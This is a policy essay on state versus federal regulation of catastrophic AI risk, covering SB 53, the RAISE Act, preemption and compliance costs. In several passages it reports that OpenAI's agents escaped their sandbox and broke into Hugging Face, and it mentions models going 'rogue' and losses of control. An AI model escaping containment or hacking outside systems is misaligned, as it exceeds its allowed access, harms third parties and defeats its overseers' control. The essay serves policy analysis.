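Congress has left the national problem of data breaches to the states. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to notify people when their data was stolen. By 2018, every state had such a law, and Congress still hadn't passed a general one. Like SB 53, these laws require disclosure, and they show that large companies can operate under 50 sets of rules for a long time. But states have been able to learn from frequent breaches, and they have much less evidence about which disclosures would help prevent an AI catastrophe.

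Congress can also act quickly when a national industry objects to a state law. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a much weaker federal standard. Vermont's was the only such requirement in force, but about half the states were considering one. Most experts thought genetically modified food was no more dangerous than other food, so Congress gave up little safety by weakening the rule. A weak federal replacement for a state law meant to prevent mass casualties would be much harder to justify.

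Fu and Phillips-Robins think preemption is most likely after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. When they published their study in September 2025, no state had a frontier safety law in force, and they saw conflicting rules for developers as a plausible threat that had not yet materialised. The timing now looks better for a federal bill, although the three state laws are so alike that developers face less conflict than food companies or carmakers did.

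## What is the case for states acting on catastrophic risk?

Several prominent defenders of state frontier safety laws also want a federal one. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, supports state AI laws of almost every kind but wants Congress to set a federal floor for existential safety. OpenAI supported the Illinois law and still considers a federal framework essential. Their arguments mostly concern what states should do until Congress acts and how state laws might improve the eventual federal law.

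### Federal inaction and the cost of waiting

Governor Newsom made the case for state action on November 18, 2026, when he accused the federal government of a "reckless failure" to oversee AI and promised that "California isn't waiting until it is too late", according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, bases the same argument on Congress's record. Congress has never passed a general privacy law for the internet, and he regards the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a narrow exception to a generation of failure. That record is a good reason to expect delay, but it is weaker evidence of whether a particular bill will pass. Members of both parties have now drafted bills on frontier models.

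Delay matters more if AI improves quickly. In 2024, eight Californian members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047 and called the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, told Mission Local that in national security "you don't wait for an attack" before planning a response. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years.

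That estimate is a rough guess from an unnamed source, and nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Two of the eight members, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna still thinks a federal institute should do the job.

States can be slow too. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but companies don't have to comply until January 2027. Illinois's audits start a year after that.

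Acting too early can also do harm, because legislators may entrench rules that don't work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" and presents SB 53 as a way to ease it. Developers disclose what they know about the risks, officials check it, and legislators can use the results in later laws. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto.

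This argument supports a disclosure law better than it supports stricter measures. If the risks turn out to be small, a disclosure law will have made a few rich companies in California do unnecessary paperwork, while a licensing system could have delayed useful products for years.

The investment firm a16z objects that Congress's inaction doesn't authorise states to fill the gap with sweeping AI laws. That is true, but states don't need such authorisation, because they already have the police power. Rubenstein (2025) writes in *Federalism & Algorithms* that "[w]hile federal law can preempt state law, the absence of federal law cannot."

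### Protecting residents

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, was one of the Republicans who wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, he describes a responsibility to ensure that companies develop AI "in a way that protects families, consumers and our critical infrastructure". State officials would also have to deal with the aftermath of a disaster. California's emergency services office, which would help organise the response, receives incident reports under SB 53.

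An AI catastrophe would probably affect more than one state, which complicates the case for state action. Bullock suggests as a rule of thumb that a state's claim to regulate is strongest on purely local matters of health and safety, and that the federal claim is strongest on interstate commerce and national security. An engineered virus could kill people in Ohio as easily as in California, wherever the AI developer was based.

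A state has a duty to protect its residents even when a danger also threatens people elsewhere. For example, states quarantine people with diseases that can spread across borders. But legislators could act on that duty without regulating AI developers, such as by stockpiling medicine, protecting the power grid or punishing people who misuse AI. The duty supports a frontier safety law only if the law would reduce the danger.

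### Republican support for state authority

On March 3, 2026, 51 Republican state lawmakers, 13 of them from Ohio, wrote to President Trump in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They praised his AI policy but objected to federal officials pressing legislators "in Utah and other states" to abandon AI bills, some of which aimed at "mitigating risks at leading AI labs". According to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), the White House wanted states to hold off on almost all AI legislation until a federal framework passed.

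The lawmakers called the dispute "a matter of federalism" and argued that states had long served as "laboratories of democracy". They added that their constituents expected them to respond to real harms, such as deepfakes, manipulative design, data centres and chatbots that people mistake for humans. Apart from the reference to AI labs, the letter has little to do with catastrophe. It is therefore strong evidence that these Republicans want states to be free to legislate, but much weaker evidence that they want frontier safety laws.

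A larger group wrote to Congress on June 16 to oppose the three-year bar on state laws in the Great American AI Act. The letter, also published by ARI (2026), has 203 signatories from both parties, including 19 who had signed the March letter. The signatories include Bores, two sponsors of Colorado's 2024 AI Act and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican.

The signatories complained that the draft would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework" to replace them. That was wrong about frontier safety, because the draft contained federal duties stricter than California's. Their complaint was stronger for the other laws they mentioned, such as rules against developing AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers.

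Conservative and free-market organisations also disagree with one another. The American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. By contrast, the *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), published by the free-market R Street Institute, asks Congress to temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

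#### What do voters want?

The 203 lawmakers told Congress that voters were increasingly worried about the lack of safeguards on AI, but they cited no survey. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, also describes a public backlash, ranging from complaints about data centres to fears for human survival.

People who worry about AI don't necessarily want states to regulate it. Someone who fears a catastrophe might prefer one strong federal law to several weaker state laws. To measure support for state authority, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between state rules, federal rules and both, and tell them that a federal law might override state laws.

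### Can states learn from one another?

Weinberg writes that "parallel beats serial" because independent legislatures come up with ideas that a single regulator would miss. Rubenstein values federalism because it is adaptable and stops any one institution from having complete control, though he doesn't assume that states will get AI policy right.

State laws are also easier to correct than federal ones. Colorado replaced its AI Act two years after passing it, before any company had to comply. Repealing a federal law takes both chambers of Congress and usually the President, and a flawed one applies to the whole country in the meantime. But this also makes state laws easier to weaken. Colorado's legislature removed the Act's most demanding duties partly because companies disliked them.

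California may be about to move in the opposite direction. Less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom's administration published recommendations for much stricter rules:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, instead of leaving each company to choose its own.
- Independent experts would test models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut their models down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
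- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Legislators have similar plans. At a hearing on October 27, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills when the legislature returns. Leathley also reports that Anthropic told Newsom it thought courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. California has been quick to recognise weaknesses in SB 53, but none of these proposals is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January.

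#### The trouble with experiments

States learn less from one another when they copy the same text. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, so if the definition omits an important danger, all three laws omit it.

The effects of even very different state laws would be hard to compare. If Iowa lowered its speed limit and Nebraska didn't, researchers could compare road deaths in the two states. But OpenAI trains the same models for California and Nebraska, so both states face the same danger from them, and comparing the states can't show whether California's law made the models safer.

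The states can still learn about procedure. From January 2027, officials in New York and Illinois will receive reports within 72 hours, and they could compare those with the reports California gets within 15 days. The 72-hour reports might be useful or too incomplete to act on. From 2028, Illinois's auditors may also find violations that nobody in California noticed.

Catastrophes themselves provide almost no feedback because they are so rare. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year without a law and 1% with one. The law would halve the annual risk, but the chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 82% to 90%. Legislators could therefore learn very little about whether their law had worked from ten years without a catastrophe.

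Near misses, such as the losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to California's attorney general, are more common than catastrophes, so officials can learn more from them. If developers had to report these events in detail, officials could see which safeguards failed and whether failures were becoming less frequent. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after serious harm, so the state gets little of this information. Expanding incident reporting, as recommended, could teach officials more than having another state copy SB 53.

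### What has SB 53 produced so far?

SB 53 has been in force for about 11 months. The evidence is clearest on safety frameworks, because companies have to publish them, and weakest on incidents.

#### Safety frameworks

Most large developers had frameworks before the law required them, so the existence of a framework is poor evidence that the law changed anything. When the bill was before the legislature, Senator Wiener's office said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments", according to the California State Senate. The law mainly made those commitments enforceable.

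In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected safety frameworks from 12 developers and examined how each commitment in those promises changed across 12 revisions by seven of the developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. But the companies also added 173 new commitments.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, found a similar trend. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits.

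Readers can easily miss such changes. In the eight revisions that companies publicly explained, Zhu found that the explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes. In some of these cases, the company mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to the commitment. For 30% of changes, the company didn't mention the subject at all.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a company to publish a justification when it makes a material change to its framework. The share of changes that companies failed to identify clearly still rose, from 60% in three revisions before that date to 67% in five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had. AI models also did much of the coding of these changes, and no second person checked it independently.

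Another reason for caution is that Zhu's comparison used Anthropic's older voluntary policy and may partly reflect documents that SB 53 doesn't govern. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework, and its section on revisions closely follows the law's wording. The framework lists its changes, which is more than SB 53 requires. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website where it published them, so outsiders can't check the list against the old text.

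Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California could easily add this requirement, and it would make it much harder for companies to weaken their commitments unnoticed.

#### Incident reports

Developers can send incident reports and summaries of internal risks through a confidential state channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public doesn't know how many they have sent. The first yearly summary is due in January 2027.

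The Hugging Face hack, the most serious known incident of the law's first year, didn't qualify for a report. The emergency services office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That principle is reasonable, but a swarm of agents escaping from a leading developer is not a routine incident. KQED reported in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models in development had gone rogue without their developers disclosing it.

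Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the law, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", though she didn't accuse a particular company. The legislature created the law to obtain information, but eight months later she couldn't tell whether companies were obeying it.

#### Enforcement

California's attorney general isn't known to have brought a case under SB 53. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law in February, his office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

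A legal case might be hard to bring because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, the law is unclear about what counts as a company breaking its own safety framework. The dispute over OpenAI's model was about that kind of ambiguity. A court decision, even one in OpenAI's favour, would help legislators see what they need to clarify.

#### Does disclosure change anything?

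Companies can respond to a disclosure duty with vague statements, as some have under California's law on training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had posted a short document with statements as general as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google's document was similarly vague. A company could write a safety framework the same way.

Even an incomplete disclosure can be useful later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that published frameworks form a written record, which regulators can use if a company's safety claims turn out to be misleading. It argues that this gives companies only weak incentives to mislead, but accepts that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside could check. Vague promises also weaken the record, because it is hard to prove that a company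 broke them.

Newsom himself has said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The law's first year supports his view. It has given outsiders developers' promises that they can examine, and it has revealed gaps in the law's reporting rules, but there is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has made a frontier model safer.

### A national standard without Congress

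OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), made the case for reverse federalism on July 15 in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He argues that states can create "a de facto national standard" step by step by passing laws that "mirror one another". He says these laws should share a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits.

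The idea seems to be spreading. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes similar legislation in both states. Neither bill has become law, so the standard still depends on three legislatures.

The effect of these state laws is also only partly national. Anyone in the country can read a framework published under SB 53, and the company's safeguards protect users everywhere. But incident reports go only to the states that require them. If a developer lost control of a model and it threatened Wyoming's power grid, these laws wouldn't require the developer to tell Wyoming's regulators.

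OpenAI has an obvious interest in influencing what states copy. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes reverse federalism as a backup plan to win state laws the industry can accept while Congress is deadlocked. Gizmodo sees it as an effort to make the patchwork of state laws as favourable to the company as possible. Still, Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audits.

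Lehane also wants to limit what states do. He thinks federal experts, not states, should manage major national security risks and carry out highly technical reviews. California's plan to set safety standards and order emergency shutdowns would probably go beyond those limits.

Six days after Lehane published his article, OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. By late August, the company wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), though it had once opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wants only weak rules. It also suggests that if many more states had copied SB 53 by July, they would have adopted a standard that one of its leading supporters soon found inadequate.

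Reverse federalism therefore conflicts with the argument for experimentation, because states can learn less when they follow one another closely. A workable compromise would be for each state to copy the common parts and test one addition, as Illinois did with its audit.

### A model and a bargaining chip for Congress

State laws can also help Congress write a federal one. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules proposed codifying the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The Great American AI Act, released the same week, borrowed heavily from SB 53.

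These laws have barely been tested. SB 53 had been in force for only five months when the draft appeared, and the other two laws still haven't taken effect. But Congress can already learn from what went wrong. For example, the Hugging Face hack exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules that the FRONTIER Act would probably close.

State laws also give supporters of federal safety rules something to trade. Developers with no state duties would have little reason to accept federal ones, but if several states regulate them, they may accept real federal duties in exchange for a single national law. In November 2025, Bullock argued that Republicans would have to offer a substantive federal AI policy to win over enough Democratic senators to pass preemption, though he thought the most likely outcome was still no deal.

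Federal proposals have since become more demanding. State laws may have contributed, but Anthropic's Mythos model may have too, because it made the dangers harder to dismiss.

The risk is that Congress replaces strong state laws with weak federal ones. Bullock proposes displacing each state provision only in exchange for a matching federal one. If Congress protected whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, it could displace the whistleblower section of SB 53 and leave the rest in place.

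The coalition letter published by R Street asks Congress to preempt certain state laws while it develops "a durable national framework". That order would give companies much of what they want before they agreed to any federal duties. If Congress suspended the frontier safety laws first, developers would have less reason to support a framework, and they could ask for a longer suspension when the first one ran out.

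## What is the case for leaving catastrophic risk to Washington?

People who want Washington to take charge of catastrophic risk usually argue that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the states should not. Most of their arguments support the first claim better than the second.

### Rules made by other people's legislators

Kevin Frazier objects to state training rules on constitutional grounds, but his objection is more persuasive as an argument about democracy. If a California rule changes how a developer trains a model for the whole country, people in Ohio have to live with the result but can't vote out California's legislators. Frazier (2025) warned Congress in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* that Americans would be "under the thumbs of state legislators over which they have no control". He compared this to the years before the Constitution, when New York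 charged fees on every ship that passed through its waters. In an essay version, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he added that training a second model for the rest of the country would be "a billion dollar undertaking".

A state that considers only its own residents can make such rules too lax or too strict. Suppose a training rule would prevent $10 billion of expected damage, spread evenly across the country, and would cost Californians $3 billion. About 12% of Americans live in California, so Californians would get only $1.2 billion of the benefit, and a selfish legislature would reject the rule even though it was good for the country. If the costs fell nationwide and the benefits mostly in California, the same legislature might pass a rule that was bad for the country. Frazier's argument is therefore a good reason for Congress to decide, because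 only Congress represents everyone affected, but it doesn't justify assuming that state rules will be too strict.

Frazier's argument also fits the existing laws poorly. SB 53 lets developers train their models however they like, as long as they publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The argument would apply much better to California's plans for baseline safety standards and limits on recursive self-improvement, since a developer might have to change a model for everyone to comply.

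Like the investment firm a16z, Frazier denies that federal inaction gives states permission to act. National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025), an opinion piece supporting that year's moratorium, goes further and calls the lack of a federal AI law "a deliberate pause—a feature, not a bug". The article appeared on June 30, and the next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators had many reasons for that vote, but the result makes it hard to argue that Congress had deliberately chosen a pause.

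### What differing rules cost

The economic argument is that companies have to study and follow every state's rules, which is hardest on small companies because they have fewer lawyers. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* says the burden could effectively shut start-ups with little capital out of the market. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that Chinese companies follow a single national framework.

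Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) argue that businesses operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". If so, a company can often follow the strictest rule everywhere, with one compliance programme rather than 50. Costs rise most when state rules contradict each other or when each state requires the same information in a different form.

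The frontier safety laws have mostly avoided both problems. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "a coherent compliance regime" with shared definitions and core duties. Their main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the laws have little direct effect on small firms.

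#### Who made the estimates?

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53, although the law has been in force since January. People in the debate mostly cite cost forecasts for other laws. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute article, compares several official forecasts. The trade group ACT | The App Association (2025) cites an EU-funded study, and the Chamber ran its own model.

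| Who made or paid for the estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Commerce Department | A proposed federal reporting rule for developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters | 5,000 hours a year in total, for up to 15 companies |
| An executive at Pundi X, a payments company | The same rule | $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company |
| Rinehart, using three AI chatbots | The same rule | 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year |
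| Economists commissioned by California | Privacy rules on risk assessments | 120 hours, or $6,768, per business in the first year |
| The same economists | Privacy rules on automated decisions | $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, extending a Common Sense Institute study | Colorado's 2024 AI Act, applied nationwide | Up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP lost by 2030 |
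| A study funded by the EU | AI systems subject to regulation | 17.22% of the total cost of building the system |

The Commerce Department's estimate is the closest match to a frontier safety law. It covers a rule, prompted by President Biden's 2023 order, that would have required quarterly notices and answers to follow-up questions. The estimated 5,000 hours, spread over 15 companies, comes to 333 hours each. That would cost each company about $33,500 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers.

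The Chamber and two technology trade groups said the department's figure was far too low, and they may be right. Rinehart reports that federal auditors reviewed such paperwork estimates in 2018 and found huge errors in both directions. But even the Pundi X executive's highest figure is only 0.16% of $500 million, the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin. This suggests that reporting alone is cheap for a company of that size, but it doesn't give a total cost for the state laws, because a safety framework or an Illinois audit could cost considerably more than quarterly reports.

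The Chamber's much larger numbers concern a law that required businesses to guard against discrimination. Colorado replaced that law before it took effect, so there is no experience to check the numbers against. The results also depend heavily on the model. The underlying study predicted that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under the law. The Chamber, which lobbies for preemption, put national job losses at about 18 times Colorado's but lost output at less than eight times Colorado's, even though the national economy is about 50 times as large.

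#### Are small firms paying for frontier laws?

In a Chamber survey reported by CIO Dive, 65% of small businesses were concerned about the cost of litigation and of complying with differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 percentage points from 2024. That figure combines concern about several kinds of law and does not measure what businesses spent on any of them.

Even Colorado's abandoned Act exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessment duties, as S&P Global notes. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, examined 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33 of them, in 12 states, put specific duties on those who develop or deploy AI. The count supports Hayden's reply to David Sacks, who had complained of 50 states going in 50 directions. But 33 laws can still be expensive to comply with, and states have passed more since.

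Crenshaw and Richards give the example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand into another state. Preempting SB 53 would not help that owner, whose costs would come from laws on hiring, pricing or customer data. Congress could reduce those costs by preempting laws on the use of AI, but that decision has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The argument about conflicting rules could become stronger for frontier developers too, because New York's new office can add reporting requirements and California wants its own safety standards. But even if Congress set a single national standard, developers that sell in Europe would still have to follow the EU's rules. According to CSIS, the EU's heaviest duties begin at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and cover a wider range of harms.

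### Who can judge the danger?

A biologist at a state agency may not have the security clearance needed to learn which weapons research is most dangerous. The federal government employs people with that clearance, and it already tests models. CSIS reports that CAISI, the federal centre for evaluating AI, has agreements to test new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. President Trump's June order put the National Security Agency in charge of voluntary reviews of what frontier models can do in cyberattacks.

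Bullock argues that AI might create serious threats to national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Only the federal government could then carry out the complicated regulation required, but it can't build up the necessary staff and experience in a few months. Bullock therefore concludes that Congress should start now, even if its first law adds little to what the states already require.

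A state may lack a regulator with the power and funding to set detailed audit standards. Illinois's SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no agency explicit power to define them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let CAISI write detailed rules for auditors and given it $100 million a year.

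#### The Fable order

On June 12, 2026, the federal government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model related to Mythos. According to Bullock, this in effect required Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the administration also asked OpenAI that month to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6, and says the two steps together created "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

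No state could have done this, and no state agency had comparable information about the model's cyber capabilities. But Bullock thinks the government was caught by surprise and used powers that weren't designed for AI, without giving the company due process. The episode also weakens Frazier's suggestion that state laws are the main threat to Americans' access to new models, since a federal order took a model away and SB 53 isn't known to have delayed one.

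#### Ability and willingness

Federal experts can protect the public only if their superiors let them. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department would run the system. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A developer could also end its agreement with CAISI, but SB 53 would still require it to publish summaries of its own risk assessments.

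States can also use federal expertise without giving up their laws, since all three frontier safety laws let officials accept some federal standards in place of their own. The state would impose the legal duty, and federal specialists would decide what counts as a good test. This works only if the federal government writes a suitable standard. The expertise argument strongly supports a federal law, but it justifies displacing a state law only after federal experts have the power and instructions to do the same job.

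### Foreign rivals and agreements

A catastrophe in California could begin with a model trained in China by a company that has never filed anything with the state. California can't send inspectors to a Chinese data centre, and the Constitution forbids states to make treaties. Only the federal government has the intelligence agencies needed to check compliance with an agreement to limit dangerous training. It is also the only one that can offer something in return for such an agreement, such as looser controls on exports of computer chips.

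Supporters of federal control tend to mention diplomacy without developing the argument. Frazier cites Alexander Hamilton's complaint that experiments by individual states undermined uniformity in trade and diplomacy. The June draft would have directed two federal agencies to seek alliances with friendly governments on AI research and technical standards, but such alliances wouldn't bind China.

The need for an agreement with China is a poor reason to cancel SB 53 before anyone has negotiated one. If an agreement conflicted with state law, Congress could override the conflicting provision when it implemented the agreement. State laws might even help American negotiators. CSIS finds that state bills, the EU's code of practice and the commitments that 20 leading AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 share the same core measures: a published safety framework, risk assessment and steps to reduce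 the risk.

Competition with China is a reason to prefer light or fast regulation, whichever government is responsible. Another version of the argument for leaving regulation to Washington is that state laws will slow American companies and let China overtake them, but federal rules could do that too. A three-month federal licensing process would delay a model as long as a three-month process in New York.

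### False assurance and delay

A weak law can be worse than none if people believe it protects them. Governor Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 gives it some support. Bullock describes xAI's safety framework as "barebones", even though the company's founder, Elon Musk, has often warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Bullock also thinks California has no realistic way to demand more.

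It is much less clear whether such documents reassure anyone. A careful reader can see that xAI's framework is thin, which is useful to know. The greater danger is that legislators will cite SB 53 as proof that they have dealt with the problem. California's legislators have not made that claim, and they began planning a stricter law after the Hugging Face hack.

*Preempting Fragmentation* makes a different argument about delay. It predicted that New York's RAISE Act would create auditors whose income depended on the law and who would resist any attempt to loosen it. Established developers might resist too, if the law kept out competitors. The mechanism is plausible, but the prediction was wrong about New York, which dropped the audits before the act took effect, as companies had wanted.

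CSIS offers better evidence that an early law can hold back later ones. It suggests that the final, milder version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with New York's act and a Massachusetts bill quickly moving towards California's benchmark. The June federal draft also borrowed from SB 53. California's compromise may therefore have led other legislatures to aim lower.

But the draft also added licensed auditors and federal rulemaking, and the July bill added emergency orders. State laws gave Congress a starting point and did not limit what it could add. A federal law could be much harder to revise. Bullock worries that passing the June draft unchanged might lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework", because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws.

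### Three groups that want a national standard

Supporters of a national standard want very different things from it, and the phrase hides the disagreement.

**Some proposals would let strong federal rules replace state ones.** ARI wants standards set by government rather than developers, testing before release, and a clear procedure for stopping a dangerous model. It would accept narrow preemption of state rules on the same subject, but only after Congress had enacted and implemented a strong federal system. Bullock would similarly trade each state duty for a federal equivalent. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) study, Fu and Phillips-Robins also see national security risks as an obvious place for Congress to start, but they doubt that it needs to preempt state AI law broadly.

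Some supporters of federal regulation want the rules to be light. Londono, at the Cato Institute, wants a federal law that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The Chamber also wants consistent federal standards, mainly to end the patchwork of state laws. People in this group often accept disclosure requirements but not government approval of models.

Some who would leave catastrophic risk to Washington want little regulation at any level. The 2025 moratorium would have served this group best. Critics say the White House's March 2026 framework also takes this approach. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on LessWrong, welcomes the framework's protections for free speech but objects that it would replace the most important state laws with almost nothing.

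Frazier accepts that advanced AI poses "genuine risks" and wants the federal government to control the direction and pace of its development, but he doesn't specify how strict that control should be. He would leave states to regulate how people use AI, and suggests that their laws include expiry dates and regular independent reviews.

These groups can sign the same letter against a patchwork of state laws and still oppose one another's bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, with its emergency orders, might satisfy much of the first group and alarm the other two.

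### Dean Ball's three-year pause

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published the most detailed plan from the second group soon after California enacted SB 53. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, in his newsletter, sets out a bill with four main elements:

- Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks.
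- Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification", which describes how they intend the model to behave. An annex would explain any changes they make for children.
- For three years, states could not enact AI laws aimed at developers on four subjects: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health.
- Courts would continue to apply negligence and other general law to AI.

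The pause would end automatically, but the federal disclosure duties would be permanent. States could still control how schools or therapists use AI and what their own agencies buy.

Ball thinks there is enough evidence that frontier models can help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify modest action, but that detailed government rules would probably do more harm than good. Earlier that year, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) had proposed voluntary certification by private bodies, which would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse. His later plan drops that protection, after what he calls a "change of heart" about the common law.

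Ball's plan improves on the state laws in one way, by using a spending test to decide which companies to cover. He points to Safe Superintelligence, which spends large sums on research but intends to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. It probably has too little revenue for SB 53's main duties to apply. Ball's test would cover it, but the FRONTIER Act's might not, because that bill covers only companies with both high spending and at least $50 million in revenue.

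His plan would give the public less than SB 53 in other ways. Its federal duties, as he describes them, only require developers to publish documents, not to report incidents to the government or protect whistleblowers. The four subjects of the pause also seem badly matched to his aims. The pause would stop a state from requiring a developer to publish a safety framework, but it might not stop a state from banning the release of dangerous models, since such a ban isn't obviously a law on disclosure, pricing, discrimination or mental health. Legislators wanting to act on catastrophic risk might therefore turn to much stricter laws than the ones he blocks.

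Ball concedes that it is hard to choose what to preempt before the country has decided what policy it wants, and he describes the pause as time to decide. The most important state laws the pause would block may be ones that nobody has written yet, which is also Bullock's main objection to the three-year bar in the Great American AI Act. Within about a year of Ball's proposal, Anthropic had announced Mythos and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If Congress had passed his bill at the start of 2026, states could not have imposed new disclosure duties on developers in response to either event until 2029.
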